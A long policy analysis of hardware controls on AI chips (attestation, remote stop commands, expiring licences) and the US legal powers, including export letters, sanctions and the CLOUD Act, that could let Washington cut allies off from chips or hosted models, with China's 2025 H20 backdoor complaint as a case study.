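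A refusal would do more harm where someone else relies on the result. Suppose a Dutch hospital's software sends patient records to a cloud company in Amsterdam only after receiving a valid token. If Nvidia's server were down, or Nvidia had revoked the certificates, the software would not send the records, even though the cloud company's chips still worked. The company could lose all its customers that require a token.

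Nvidia also sets the terms of access to the service. It announced that from August 2025 users would need an account and an access key, and that it would slow down requests made without a key. Nvidia's research tier does not allow use in production, so a business that depends on attestation needs a commercial agreement.

Allies can reduce this dependence but not end it. Nvidia's *Integration Options* lists two alternatives to the cloud service: a verifier on the customer's own machine, and Trust Outpost, an on-premises system for organisations with strict data-sovereignty requirements. Nvidia advertises the local verifier as having no network dependencies after setup. Intel, whose own attestation service can use an Nvidia verifier locally, says that the verifier still relies on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status. Trust Outpost keeps copies of both on site, according to Nvidia's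 *Customer-Managed Attestation*, but requires an agreement with the company. A French ministry using it could probably keep its attestation reports in-house and get through a short outage, but Nvidia would still decide which firmware counted as sound and which certificates were valid.

### Stop commands and expiring licences

A government that wanted to stop chips, not just check them, could use a stop command or an expiring licence. With a stop command, the chip runs until it receives a signed order to halt. With an expiring licence, the chip runs only while its signed permission is current, so the licensor can stop it by not renewing.

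Stop commands work poorly against smugglers, who can disconnect the chip. Petrie (2025) rejects them in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Most published proposals therefore use licences.

Licensing entered the policy debate in January 2024 with reports from two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group critical of the Chip Security Act, summarises both. RAND proposed a licence that allows a limited amount of processing and that users must renew periodically. It also proposed limiting which other chips, or how many, a chip could communicate with, which would prevent large clusters without requiring renewals. The CNAS version would also have required users to report processing data to the manufacturer.

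Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into a detailed design that could run on existing chips:

1. When it starts, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence, a small file that contains the chip's identity, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's signature.
2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the identity is its own, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
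3. It records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.75 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about 6.6 days.

The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. But Petrie notes that the licensor could ask applicants who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. Asking this every week would also raise the surveillance objection.

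In this design the regulator's public number is part of the firmware, which Nvidia or another chipmaker signs. Whoever holds the firmware signing key could release a version that accepted licences from a different regulator, or that required no licence. An allied government that had negotiated a role in issuing licences would still depend on the chipmaker not to release firmware that removed that role.

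Petrie's 2025 design builds the check into the chip itself. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A block generates a random number, and the licensor signs a licence valid only for that number. The block then adds to its allowance. The allowance falls each time the operation runs, and when it reaches zero, the block stops the operation. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. To unlock the chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

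The licensor's public key would be fixed in the chip's circuitry, so not even the chipmaker could change it after manufacture. This would protect the licensor from tampering, but an ally that fell out with the licensor could not transfer its chips to a different licensor.

### Why a licence gives more power over an ally

If an ally's chips need a licence that expires, the licensor can stop them by not renewing it. A stop command requires someone to issue an order, deliver it and answer for it, whereas a refusal to renew can look like a delay, a missing form or a policy review. The licensor can also add conditions at each renewal, and the ally has to accept them or lose the use of its chips when the licence expires.

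Disconnecting the machines, which defeats a stop command, is no help against a licence. Suppose that a data centre's licences last *T* days and that their expiry dates are evenly spread. If the licensor stops renewing, the share of chips still running after *t* days is

1 − *t*/*T*

If approvals halt, half the chips on 30-day licences stop within 15 days and all of them within 30. A longer licence gives the ally more time to negotiate or find other chips, but it gives a smuggler the same extra time. Petrie recognises that owners might save up licences to get through a halt. The 2024 paper treats this as an attack and suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

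Restarts would make the dependence on the licensor worse. Under the 2024 design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence but keeps the unused ones in its memory. Under the 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero at every start, and a saved licence no longer works because the block has generated a new random number that the licence doesn't match. With that design, a power cut in Seoul during a dispute with the licensor would leave the chips there unable to work until the licensor issued new licences.

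Accidents or sabotage could have the same effect as a refusal to renew licences. Petrie notes that chips could lose their network connection to the licensor, or that an attacker could destroy every copy of the licensing key, which would disable the chips permanently. The paper proposes licences that last for days, delivery by satellite or courier, and backup keys in several places. These are sensible precautions, but they would not protect an ally if the licensor decided not to renew.

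A stop command could halt every connected chip in a country within minutes, with no warning. Most commercial data centres are connected, so an unprepared ally might suffer more from a stop command than from a licence that expires in three weeks. But a government can prepare for a stop command by isolating its most important machines, which would still need more licences to keep running after their current ones expired.

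The published proposals differ on who would issue the licences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips should need periodic authorisation from the compute provider. Petrie's 2024 paper argues that the chipmaker should probably not decide, because it might approve licences to avoid bad publicity. The 2025 paper leaves the choice open, mentioning domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement. This choice matters more to an ally than the circuitry, because licences from its own regulator would give Washington no hold over it.

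### What exists in 2026

Nvidia already sells most of the components needed for licensing, but it does not sell the licence itself. Petrie concluded from the H100's public documentation that the chip probably has the necessary security features, and estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. If Petrie is right, an update could add licensing to accelerators already running in allied countries. Petrie suggested that governments could require owners to install the update, or make later purchases easier to approve for those who did. The security blocks, however, would need new chips, which take years to design and manufacture.

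| Function | Status in December 2026 | If the company or licensor withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | In Hopper and Blackwell chips | The chip runs on, without new fixes |
| Remote attestation | In service | The chip runs on, but customers who require a valid report may leave |
| Suspension of a cloud account | Available to any cloud company | The customer loses its rented chips |
| Stop command | No known example in Nvidia's accelerators | The chip runs on, since only an order stops it |
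| Licence checked by firmware | Published design | The chip halts when its licences run out |
| Licence checked by security blocks | Published design | The chip halts when its allowance runs out, or at the next restart |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical" but classes suspending cloud accounts as deployable now. An American cloud company can therefore already cut off a Belgian firm that rents its accelerators, and no change to the chips would prevent that.

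There is also a precedent for restricting chips that customers own. Petrie points out that Nvidia introduced limits on cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler, because it doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. Nvidia applied the mining limits to gaming cards for commercial reasons, and they did not involve remote shutdown, but they show that the company can make a chip perform worse at work its owner wants to do.

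There is reasonable but incomplete evidence that today's accelerators contain no hidden kill switch. Nvidia denies that there is one, and the discovery of one would badly hurt its business. But independent researchers can't confirm the denial because most of the relevant firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, the small memory locations through which software configures a chip. In confidential mode, 1,042 of them still returned values, and the researchers couldn't establish what they all do because Nvidia doesn't publish the specifications. They were looking for leaks of customers' data, not a kill switch, so the result isn't evidence that one exists, but it does show how much an ally has to take on trust.

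### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia set out its objections in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post appeared days after China's internet regulator announced an inquiry into the company's H20 chip, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reported. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its engineering argument still deserves an answer.

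One argument against a kill switch is that it would put the same mechanism for disabling the chip into every unit sold, whereas secure systems have several layers of defence so that no single weakness can bring them down. Anyone who learned to operate the switch could disable chips everywhere, and Nvidia's are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that allies' chips would carry this flaw too, even though the switch was meant for smugglers in China. It adds that old chips might keep their flaws for as long as they stayed in use.

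The damage a stolen signing key could do depends on the design. With a stop command, a thief who had the key could halt any reachable chip. With Petrie's licences, which can only add to a chip's allowance, the thief could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely but could not stop anyone else's. To cause a mass shutdown, an attacker would have to destroy the licensing keys or block the supply of licences for long enough. Nvidia's warning is therefore most accurate for stop commands. With licences, the equivalent danger is that every chip depends on an organisation that might fail.

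Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in means of government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access while still using the encryption. This flaw made the scheme easy to evade but did not let strangers listen in, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy misdescribes it when it says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Clipper is better evidence that determined users will get around a control, and that buyers will avoid products with one, than that hackers will take it over.

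One reply to Nvidia is that its chips already have a single point of failure, the firmware signing key. Someone who stole it could disable every Hopper and Blackwell chip that installed the thief's firmware. Petrie (2024) warns of such a theft, and of an employee adding a backdoor. Recovery might also be difficult. In a notice to data-centre customers, Nvidia says that products without a certain external security chip lack key revocation, the ability to make a chip stop trusting a compromised key.

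This reply shows that Nvidia overstated its case, but a kill switch would still add risk. Without one, a thief with the firmware key would have to write malicious firmware and get it onto each machine, and an operator who tested new releases on a few servers first might notice. A built-in stop command would remove most of that work. It would also help a government, because a company could carry out an order to use an existing switch more quickly than an order to develop one, and would find it harder to resist.

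Nvidia also directs much of its criticism at mechanisms that work without the user's knowledge or consent. That criticism would not apply to a published licensing scheme that buyers accepted in the contract. Such a scheme would be closer to another of Nvidia's comparisons, a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides that the customer shouldn't be driving. The customer's risk comes from the dealer's judgement rather than from a thief, and knowing about the remote control doesn't reduce it. Better encryption therefore does not answer this objection, which is about sovereignty.

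The post contrasts such controls with optional software that the user controls. Nvidia later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which weakens that contrast, although the software can't stop a chip.

### A chip with no disabling function

Allies could ask for accelerators that have no stop command and no licence check, but as long as the chip accepts new firmware, its maker can add either function later. Removing the chip's check for Nvidia's signature would be a bad solution, because anyone who broke into the data centre's network could then install their own firmware. It would be safer to build the chip to accept an update only with both Nvidia's signature and the owner's approval. Then neither Nvidia alone nor an intruder without the owner's key could change the firmware.

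The buyer would also need evidence that the function was absent. Petrie proposes checking for hidden changes to the security blocks by auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to photograph their circuits. Allied laboratories could use the same methods to look for an undeclared switch. They would also need to read the firmware's source code, and to repeat the work for every release, since an update could add a switch to a chip that had none. An ally could avoid this work by never updating, but its chips would then keep any security flaws discovered later.

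Without the power to switch chips off, Washington would lose a way to act on the violations it finds. If a location check shows that 2,000 accelerators have disappeared from a data centre in Malaysia, BIS can prosecute the people it can reach and refuse further sales, but the chips keep working. If the chips needed licences that expired, BIS could refuse to renew them and the chips would stop working within weeks. Stolen chips would lose most of their value. To keep them running, a smuggler would have to keep making false applications, each of which might expose the scheme.

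It is uncertain how well this would work against China. Petrie acknowledges that firmware licensing is open to physical attack, though an attack might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The security blocks are much stronger, but they are mainly meant to stop a well-funded private group, such as a secret project with a billion dollars. Petrie treats stopping a state that has the chips as a more ambitious goal, because the state might have its own chip designers and secret methods of breaking encryption. The smuggling that concerns Congress supplies chips to a country that has those resources. Even *Superintelligence Strategy*, which favours authorisation, presents such firmware features as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls.

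Since no accelerator on sale has a licence check, a promise to leave such checks out would not weaken current enforcement. But it would rule out future schemes, including the operating licence that Representative Foster wants to propose in 2027.

A compromise would be to give trusted buyers very long licences. Five years of continuous running is about 2.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> clock cycles at the H100's speed. A single licence of that size, issued at the sale, could cover a chip's working life if the design were changed to preserve unused cycles when the power goes off. A Danish university with such a licence would never have to ask Washington for a renewal. But because the licence belongs to the chip, a smuggler who bought the chip from the university a month later wouldn't need a renewal either.

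## When US law can compel the companies that hold control

Even if a licence lasted for a chip's whole working life, Nvidia would still hold the firmware signing key, and it must obey American law whatever it has told its customers. An ally therefore also needs to know what Washington could order Nvidia to do.

### What a company can promise

A contract binds the company that signs it, but not that company's government. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This was about as much as it could promise, since it could not guarantee that it would win or commit to defying an order that the courts upheld.

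Promises about how a product is designed protect a customer better, because a company can't hand over readings it never collected or decrypt files when only the customer has the key. That protection lasts until someone persuades or forces the company to change the design.

American law has separate powers for obtaining data, which matter to the surveillance objection, and for stopping a service, which matter to the sovereignty objection. The main ones work as follows:

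| Power | What Washington can order | Who must comply | Review | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act (data) | Disclosure of stored data, even if it is abroad | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | A judge approves warrants, and the provider can object | A court can forbid the provider to tell its customer |
| Section 702 (data) | Help with collecting foreigners' communications for intelligence | A broad class of communications and computing companies | A special court approves the rules each year, but not each target | Secret |
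| Export-control letter (stopping) | No supply of a named product without a licence | The company that receives the letter | None beforehand, and little afterwards | Confidential unless someone publishes it |
| Sanctions (stopping) | No dealings with a listed person or organisation | All American people and companies | None beforehand; the target can petition the Treasury or sue | The list is public, but the evidence may be classified |

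### Orders to hand over data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether American investigators could demand data that an American company stored abroad. A provider under US jurisdiction must disclose data it possesses or controls, wherever the data is stored, as EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) explains. The Act serves criminal investigations, and investigators normally need a warrant to read the contents of a message or file. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause that the message or file contains evidence of a crime.

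A provider can ask the court to change or cancel some orders if obeying them would break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, meaning one that has made an agreement with Washington under the Act. The court weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way. Britain and Australia signed the first two agreements, but the European Union still had none by the end of 2025. A provider with French data therefore had to rely on the courts' general willingness to take foreign law into account.

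On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft's French subsidiary, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded. Critics of American cloud companies tend to quote only his first answer. His testimony is good evidence of what US law allows, because he had a strong commercial reason to say the opposite, but it is not evidence that Washington had taken French public data.

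Storing chip telemetry in Europe would do little to protect it from US authorities if an American company still controlled the data. Lawyers might dispute whether running Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, makes the company a cloud provider under the CLOUD Act. The answer may not matter much, because BIS can separately demand records from companies subject to export controls, and prosecutors can subpoena an American company's business records under ordinary law.

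Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress last widened in 2024, gives a customer less protection. It lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise surveillance, for up to a year at a time, of foreigners they reasonably believe are outside the United States. Because the purpose is to collect foreign intelligence, the government doesn't have to suspect the target of a crime. A special court approves the rules for choosing targets and handling the results, but doesn't approve each target. The government then sends directives to companies, which must help and keep their help secret. A company can challenge a directive before the same court, but a foreign ministry under surveillance would normally never learn of the directive.

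The statute does not exempt allied governments. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that bears on American defence or foreign policy, and a defence ministry's AI programme could easily fit that description. The 2024 amendment extended the duty to help to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That could include data centre operators, and perhaps companies whose monitoring software runs inside data centres. No public ruling has settled whether the statute covers readings such as a chip's temperature and power use. If it does, the US government might target a user of a neocloud in Osaka without the neocloud knowing.

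### The order to Anthropic

Export controls restrict what companies may supply. BIS can use a confidential "is informed" letter to require a single company to get a licence before exporting a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and a company that ignores one risks criminal prosecution. The ordinary statute on judicial review does not apply, as with the rules under the Chip Security Act.

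*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ordering it to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

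The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. On either account, customers in Paris and Seoul lost the models because of a dispute between Washington and an American company, though no ally had done anything wrong.

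Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, as Cody reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The models returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The letter may have gone beyond what the law allows. Commerce relied partly on the idea of a deemed export, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's question releases anything, because the user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities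 by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but also doubts that using a model remotely is an export.

One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Even if its arguments were right, the suit did not help foreign customers while the models were offline. Anthropic complied within hours and a court case usually takes months, so a right to sue later is a weak safeguard for an ally that depends on a service daily.

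Since then, the government's rules for advanced models have stayed secret, which makes it hard for allies to plan around them. In early August the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for the companies that develop these models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls the framework voluntary in name only. One open question, according to Conner, is whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described the government's approach as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

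### The prosecutor's email

After declaring a national emergency, the President can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block a foreign person's property and forbid Americans to deal with that person. The Treasury administers the list of sanctioned persons. The ban can cover services as well as goods, and Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. However, the Act protects the exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers but probably not AI chips.

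In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigations of Israel and the United States. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. European politicians took the report as proof that Washington could cut an institution off from its email.

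Microsoft disputed part of this, saying it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Both versions can be true, since Khan could have lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs. Microsoft did not say at the time exactly who had disconnected Khan or who had made the decision.

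The case is therefore weaker evidence than many retellings suggest. Washington did not order Microsoft to cut off the court, and the court kept its email. But because of the sanctions, an official of an international body in the Netherlands lost an American service without any Dutch court being involved. If the Treasury put a Dutch cloud company on the sanctions list, Nvidia would have to stop selling it chips, and probably also stop supplying firmware, attestation and support.

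### The remote access rule

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought into force on 19 November 2026 comes closer to covering chips already in use. Chinese companies can legally rent accelerators that they could not legally buy, often from data centres in South-East Asia. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The announcement attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

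The rule has a worldwide part and a regional part. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes both:

- **Worldwide:** a supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
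- **Regional:** advanced chips need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can be exempt, provided that the exporter reports the transaction.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is

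12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A neocloud in Frankfurt could rent 500 H100s to a company from Shanghai without crossing the threshold, but not 1,000. It couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network.

The regional part treats cloud companies differently according to their nationality. An American company could receive accelerators at its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese company building a data centre nearby would generally need one. The Chip Security Act's drafters gave American firms a similar advantage when they first allowed companies to certify their own chips.

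The most revealing provision for allies covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later offers enough of their capacity to Chinese ones, the change can require an American licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington thus asserts authority over what a company in Germany does with machines it already owns, though it enforces that authority by threatening to withhold future shipments rather than by stopping the machines.

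### The American defence

The State Department has twice in recent months told its diplomats to answer allied complaints about these powers. Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk* (2026) describes a cable that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent on 16 July, after the Anthropic order. The cable denied that the government had a "magic button" and rejected "kill switch" as a description of "pausing narrow uses" of a technology or asking for 30 days of testing before release. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, had said that the United States held a real kill switch and was "more than willing to use it".

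Grudler had the stronger argument about hosted models. The June letter paused all use by all foreigners, and it took effect the same evening.

A second cable, dated 23 November, defends the CLOUD Act and gives diplomats until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign governments. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), the cable argues that American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and judicial review, and that many other countries have similar powers to demand data across borders. It also argues that the Act should not be equated with China's data laws, which it says give companies neither due process nor a right of appeal.

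These arguments are strong for ordinary criminal cases. A judge has to approve a warrant. Since August 2026, the European Union's e-evidence regulation has also let prosecutors in member states demand data from providers that serve the EU, wherever the data is stored. A government that uses such a power can't easily call the American version illegitimate. The comparison with China is also partly fair, because American companies do take their government to court and sometimes win.

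They don't address the other complaints. Section 702 doesn't require a judge to approve each target, and that approval is one reason a criminal warrant is reassuring. The right to contest a demand for data doesn't help a customer if Washington orders a company to stop serving them.

American officials can also point out that their chip controls target adversaries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains guidance of 31 May, under which the licence requirement covers subsidiaries of companies from arms-embargoed countries wherever they operate. A German-owned company in Germany is not covered. The worldwide part of the remote access rule also depends on who the customer is. There is also evidence that allied objections can change American policy. The administration dropped the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have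 required licences worldwide, after companies and allies protested.

Despite their stated aim, US measures against adversaries can also catch allies by accident, and Washington can deliberately target an ally that defies it on a security matter. Two of the five countries in the regional part of the November rule, Brazil and Thailand, are formally major non-NATO allies of the United States. The June letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to all foreign nationals. In December 2020, Washington barred export licences for the defence procurement agency of Turkey, a NATO member, because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles.

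Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that the administration's habit of using tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals made the State Department's case hard to sell. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary in the department, called attempts to replace American technology with native AI "backward and counterproductive". He may be right about the economics, but that does not reduce the risk Fishman describes.

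### From hosted services to installed chips

The July cable also offered foreign buyers an assurance about infrastructure from American AI companies: "They build it. It's yours." This is largely true in 2026 of accelerators that the customer owns. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from a user in Lyon because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, but a customer's H100 in Lyon would keep working even if Nvidia supplied nothing more.

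The cases show that Washington will interrupt an American service abroad, can do so within hours, and may accept harm to allies as a side effect. Each order required a company to stop supplying something, so the cases don't show that Washington can disable hardware its allies have already installed. But Nvidia's customers do depend on some continuing supplies, such as firmware updates and, in some cases, attestation, which are exposed to the same kind of order as Anthropic's models.

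If a chip needed a licence that expires, the whole chip would depend on renewals, and existing export controls could require the licensor to stop sending them. In December 2024 BIS confirmed in its rules that a software key that unlocks hardware, or renews the right to use it, falls under the same controls as the hardware. A letter like Anthropic's could forbid an American licensor to renew licences for a particular country.

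Ordering Nvidia to write, sign and send firmware that disabled a customer's chips would be very different, because the company would have to do something new. In 2016, American courts came close to deciding whether the government can require this. A federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI open a dead attacker's iPhone, which would have accepted the software only with Apple's signature. Apple fought the order, the FBI found another way in, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. The sanctions statute allows the President to "direct and compel" some dealings in foreign-owned property. An administration might rely on those words, but there is no public example of a president using them to make a company disable a customer's machines.

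In the iPhone case, Apple argued that the government was forcing it to create something dangerous that did not yet exist. Nvidia could not make that argument if its chips already had a stop command.

The government might also get companies to comply without a legal order. Nvidia needs Washington's approval for sales to China worth billions of dollars, so it has reason to agree to a request that it could have defeated in court. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, sees export controls as a way to restrain American AI companies. He was not talking about allies' chips, but a company under that kind of pressure may not resist for long on behalf of a foreign customer.

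How long such pressure could last would depend partly on what alternatives buyers have. According to Cody, the Anthropic order was reversed because comparable models were available elsewhere, which made the restriction hard to sustain. Advanced accelerators have fewer alternative suppliers, so Washington could probably keep up a restriction on chips, or on the licences to run them, for much longer than three weeks.

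## China's 2025 complaint about H20 backdoors

China, a large buyer, has turned down American accelerators it could legally have bought. Its public case against them began in July 2025, when its internet regulator raised concerns about location tracking and remote shutdown, the two capabilities that worry allies. But China is also a rival with its own chip industry, so its motive may differ from an ally's whether or not the allegation is sound.

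### The summons

The H20 is an accelerator that Nvidia developed for the Chinese market after Washington tightened its export controls in 2023. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* describes it as a slimmed-down H100. Its total processing performance, as measured in the November 2026 rule, is about 2,400, compared with 15,800 for the H100. Both chips are from the Hopper generation, which runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

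Washington blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to a Reuters story cited in *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, a Chinese-language report by the German broadcaster DW.

On 21 July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips to control devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. Readers in Beijing could take "existing" as an admission that some chips already had such features.

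On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the announcement. The CAC cited US lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking features, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". It told Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 chips sold in China, and to submit supporting materials.

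English versions of the Chinese statement differ on what the experts had revealed. In Geopolitechs' translation, the location-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies are mature, which could mean only that Nvidia knows how to build them. In TRT World's (2025) version, the chips contain these technologies. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a version in which the chips have location tracking and allow remote shutdown. The Chinese wording (已成熟, "already mature") fits the weaker reading, that Nvidia knows how to build the technologies.

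The claim that the technology is mature is roughly true for location, since engineers have demonstrated timing-based location checks on the H100, but it is exaggerated for remote shutdown, which existed only in published designs. The CAC didn't name its experts or offer evidence that the H20 itself had a backdoor.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company that refuses to fix a security flaw at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The CAC had not opened a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been much more serious. It had opened one on Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023, and failed the company within two months without publishing the flaws it said it had found. Some operators of critical infrastructure, a category made up mainly of government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to drop Micron's products, and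 other Chinese firms became wary of them.

### Nvidia's denial and the advice to buyers

Nvidia answered the same day. It told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia clearly denied remote shutdown but was less clear about location, because a server can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies without controlling it. A few days later, in a post opposing kill switches, Nvidia added that its chips contained no spyware.

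The CAC had in effect asked Nvidia to prove that the H20 had no backdoors. Documents alone can't prove that, and neither side appears to have published what Nvidia submitted.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices that discouraged use of the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private firms from using the chip for government or national security work. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but the later import figures are consistent with their account.

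China's state broadcaster, CGTN, took the argument to companies worldwide in an English-language commentary, *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* It said the Chip Security Act included a remote kill switch and asked whether buyers of American chips truly owned them. Export Compliance Daily had already reported that the bill would not require kill switches, though the open-ended second stage of the original text gave CGTN's claim some basis.

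CGTN also cited PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. PRISM is evidence that Washington has obtained foreigners' data from American technology companies, but the programme relied on legal orders to those companies under Section 702, not on software backdoors as CGTN claims. That distinction does little to reassure a foreign government, since a company can receive such an order even if its products have no backdoor.

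### Trackers in the crates

The most concrete item in CGTN's commentary was an August 2025 Reuters report about tracking devices in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. CGTN described the trackers as small components, often on motherboards, and concluded that the technology proposed in the bill was already in use. Reuters had reported something narrower: American officials had put trackers in selected shipments that they thought were at high risk of illegal diversion to China, usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

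Someone added these devices after Nvidia made the chips, so they are not evidence about the chips' design. If anything, they are slight evidence against a built-in tracker, because officials who could already locate any H100 remotely would have less reason to hide a transmitter in its box. A tracker in the box also cannot stop a chip or show what it is computing.

The trackers support a limited form of the surveillance objection, because they show that American officials will follow hardware without telling the buyer. Smuggled servers often pass through a third country, so a hidden tracker might transmit its location from a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore without that country's government knowing. An ally that accepted every assurance about Nvidia's chips would still have to inspect the rest of the server for trackers.

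### Did anyone find a backdoor?

The CAC has published no technical proof, and no independent researcher is known to have found a backdoor in the H20. Schneier, a prominent security expert, relayed the accusation but added no finding of his own.

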